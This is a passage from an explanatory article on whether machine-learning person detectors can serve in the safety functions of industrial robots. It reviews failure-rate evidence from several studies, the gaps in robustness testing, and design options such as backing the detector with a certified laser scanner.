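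The team therefore treated the result as a reason for another round of development. It already runs a conventional program that detects motion without AI. This program can detect a moving person in a fire protection suit whom the network has never learned to recognise. It can't detect somebody lying still, and it also reacts to transport vehicles.

The hard test set covers some shifted inputs, but Kurzidem and colleagues report no tests with adversarial ones. Their example robustness requirement allows at most 0.01% new errors when faint noise is added to clear images, so it does not cover printed patches.

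*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine learning component of SMIRK, a research system that brakes a simulated car for pedestrians. This is a narrower claim than the main title suggests. The system includes a monitor for images unlike the training data, so its design accounts for shifted inputs. But a simulator cannot show whether a printed pattern hides a real person from a real camera. For a factory, the case is more useful as a model of how to connect requirements with evidence than as evidence about robustness.

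### A failure rate on one actor's movements

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) reach the hourly figure for PL d under stated conditions. They use two cameras to estimate where a person's joints are and where they will be in the next fraction of a second. They draw a sphere around each predicted joint and calibrate its size on recordings not used in training, so that it should contain the true position 99.99% of the time. The robot may move only if it can stop before touching any of these spheres.

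They then estimate the dangerous failures per hour as

checks per hour × chance of a wrong prediction × chance that a wrong prediction leads to contact

The robot checks its path 900,000 times an hour. At least one joint lay outside its sphere in 1.3% of the predictions. The team replayed these failures at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot, and four led to dangerous contact. Multiplying the three rates gives about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous contacts per hour. Allowing for chance, the team puts the rate below 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ with 99.999% confidence, just under the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶.

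The high confidence applies only to the test conditions. The movements came from one actor in a public collection of recordings, and the simulation put the person in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. The method also assumes that exactly one person is present. Its monitor for unfamiliar images scored 0.9976 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the unfamiliar images were pictures of tigers, which are much easier to tell apart from the training data than pictures of a kneeling mechanic would be. On the test recordings, the monitor removed only 2 of the 436 wrong predictions.

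Thumm and colleagues call the figure necessary but not sufficient for PL d. Their system has a single channel, so one hardware fault can disable it.

| Study | Shifted inputs | Hostile inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson | Varied light and backgrounds, but no separate test set | Excluded by assumption |
| Kurzidem and colleagues | Hidden, covered and bending people | None reported |
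| Borg and colleagues | Monitor for unfamiliar images, in simulation | No evidence from printed patterns and real cameras |
| Thumm and colleagues | Tiger pictures and movements in scrambled order | None reported |

### What a manufacturer can do about an unanswered challenge

A manufacturer that cannot answer a challenge can narrow the conditions of use. It might sell the device only for use by trained staff, at walking speed, in halls it has tested. Each exclusion avoids some tests but also loses some customers, and every new site needs its own tests. Kurzidem and colleagues write down each condition with its limits and assumptions, which makes it easier to see which conditions a sensor can enforce. The manufacturer must still cover foreseeable misuse.

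Controlling clothing and lighting makes the workplace more like the test conditions. The employer issues approved overalls, keeps spare ones for visitors and maintains the lamps, while a light sensor stops the robot if they fail. This should work well against unfamiliar workwear and makes adversarial clothing rarer. But any change of fabric requires a new test, failed lamps stop production, and a supervisor has to notice anyone who forgot their overalls. Overalls also don't help the detector find someone who is kneeling or hidden behind a pallet.

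Claiming a lower performance level requires less evidence. If no dangerous failure occurs, a manufacturer needs about 3 million hours of operation to show the PL d limit with 95% confidence, but only 300,000 hours for PL b. A hundred robots running day and night would collect those 300,000 hours in about four months, while laser scanners protected the workers and recorded every entry for comparison. The result would hold only for conditions like those during the trial, so it would provide little evidence about how the detector handles an adversarial pattern that nobody wore.

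Giving the detector a lower rating does not reduce the hazard. Under the Fraunhofer procedure, a team that cannot meet a requirement renegotiates it, but for a robot that needs PL d, this has to include a change to the machine. The designer could make the arm slower or lighter, or keep people farther away. These changes give up some of the speed and floor space that the detector was supposed to gain.

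The last option is to keep the learned detector outside the safety function, so that a conventional sensor provides all the required protection. Suppose the arm takes 0.8 seconds to stop from full speed and 0.3 seconds from reduced speed. A person walks 1.28 metres in the longer time and 0.48 metres in the shorter one. If a laser scanner stops the arm whenever somebody comes within 1.28 metres, the detector can slow the arm earlier for smoother operation, and the scanner still protects anyone the detector misses. If the designer reduces the distance to 0.48 metres because the detector should already have slowed the arm, a miss makes that distance 80 centimetres too short, so the detector is part of the safety function.

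Keeping the network outside the safety function therefore takes up an extra 80 centimetres of floor on every side of the robot in this example, and the arm also stops for transport vehicles that come within the scanner's range. But the manufacturer doesn't need to prove how often the network misses people, and adversarial clothing can at most reduce productivity, though the scanner still has its own blind spots.

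### Where companies and safety engineers disagree

The chip maker NVIDIA argues that traditional protection no longer works as robots begin to work outside cages, and calls AI-driven safety "the key". Its platform, Halos for Robotics, combines a computer for robots with safety software. The robot maker Agility is building both into its own system for detecting people around its humanoid robot, Digit. Because Digit walks on two legs and can fall if it loses power, it is harder to stop than a robot arm, so detecting people early is more valuable.

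NVIDIA describes an isolated part of the chip as capable of SIL 3 and the protocol for sensor data as SIL 2. These ratings concern faults in the platform's electronics and data, so Agility would still need evidence that its detector finds people. NVIDIA also says it convenes the group writing the draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, so a company that sells this technology has a leading role in drafting the requirements for it.

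*Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an article in the workplace safety trade magazine EHS Today, takes the opposite position. It accepts AI for navigation, routing and efficiency, but argues that safety should be kept separate because AI can behave unpredictably in rare situations. The published tests support this when a learned detector is the only protection. They give less support for excluding AI from safety entirely, because a learned detector that can only add stops to those of a certified scanner may detect a person leaning in above the scanner's beam.

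Fraunhofer IKS is between the two, combining a learned detector with rule-based methods. It presented the prototype to machine builders, robotics and sensor companies and the testing organisation TÜV at the end of 2025, and still calls the safety of AI components an open issue. The sharpest disagreement is over whether a network may cancel a stop. These systems are commercially attractive because the robot can keep running when the network identifies a vehicle, but a wrong identification removes protection that a simpler sensor would have given.
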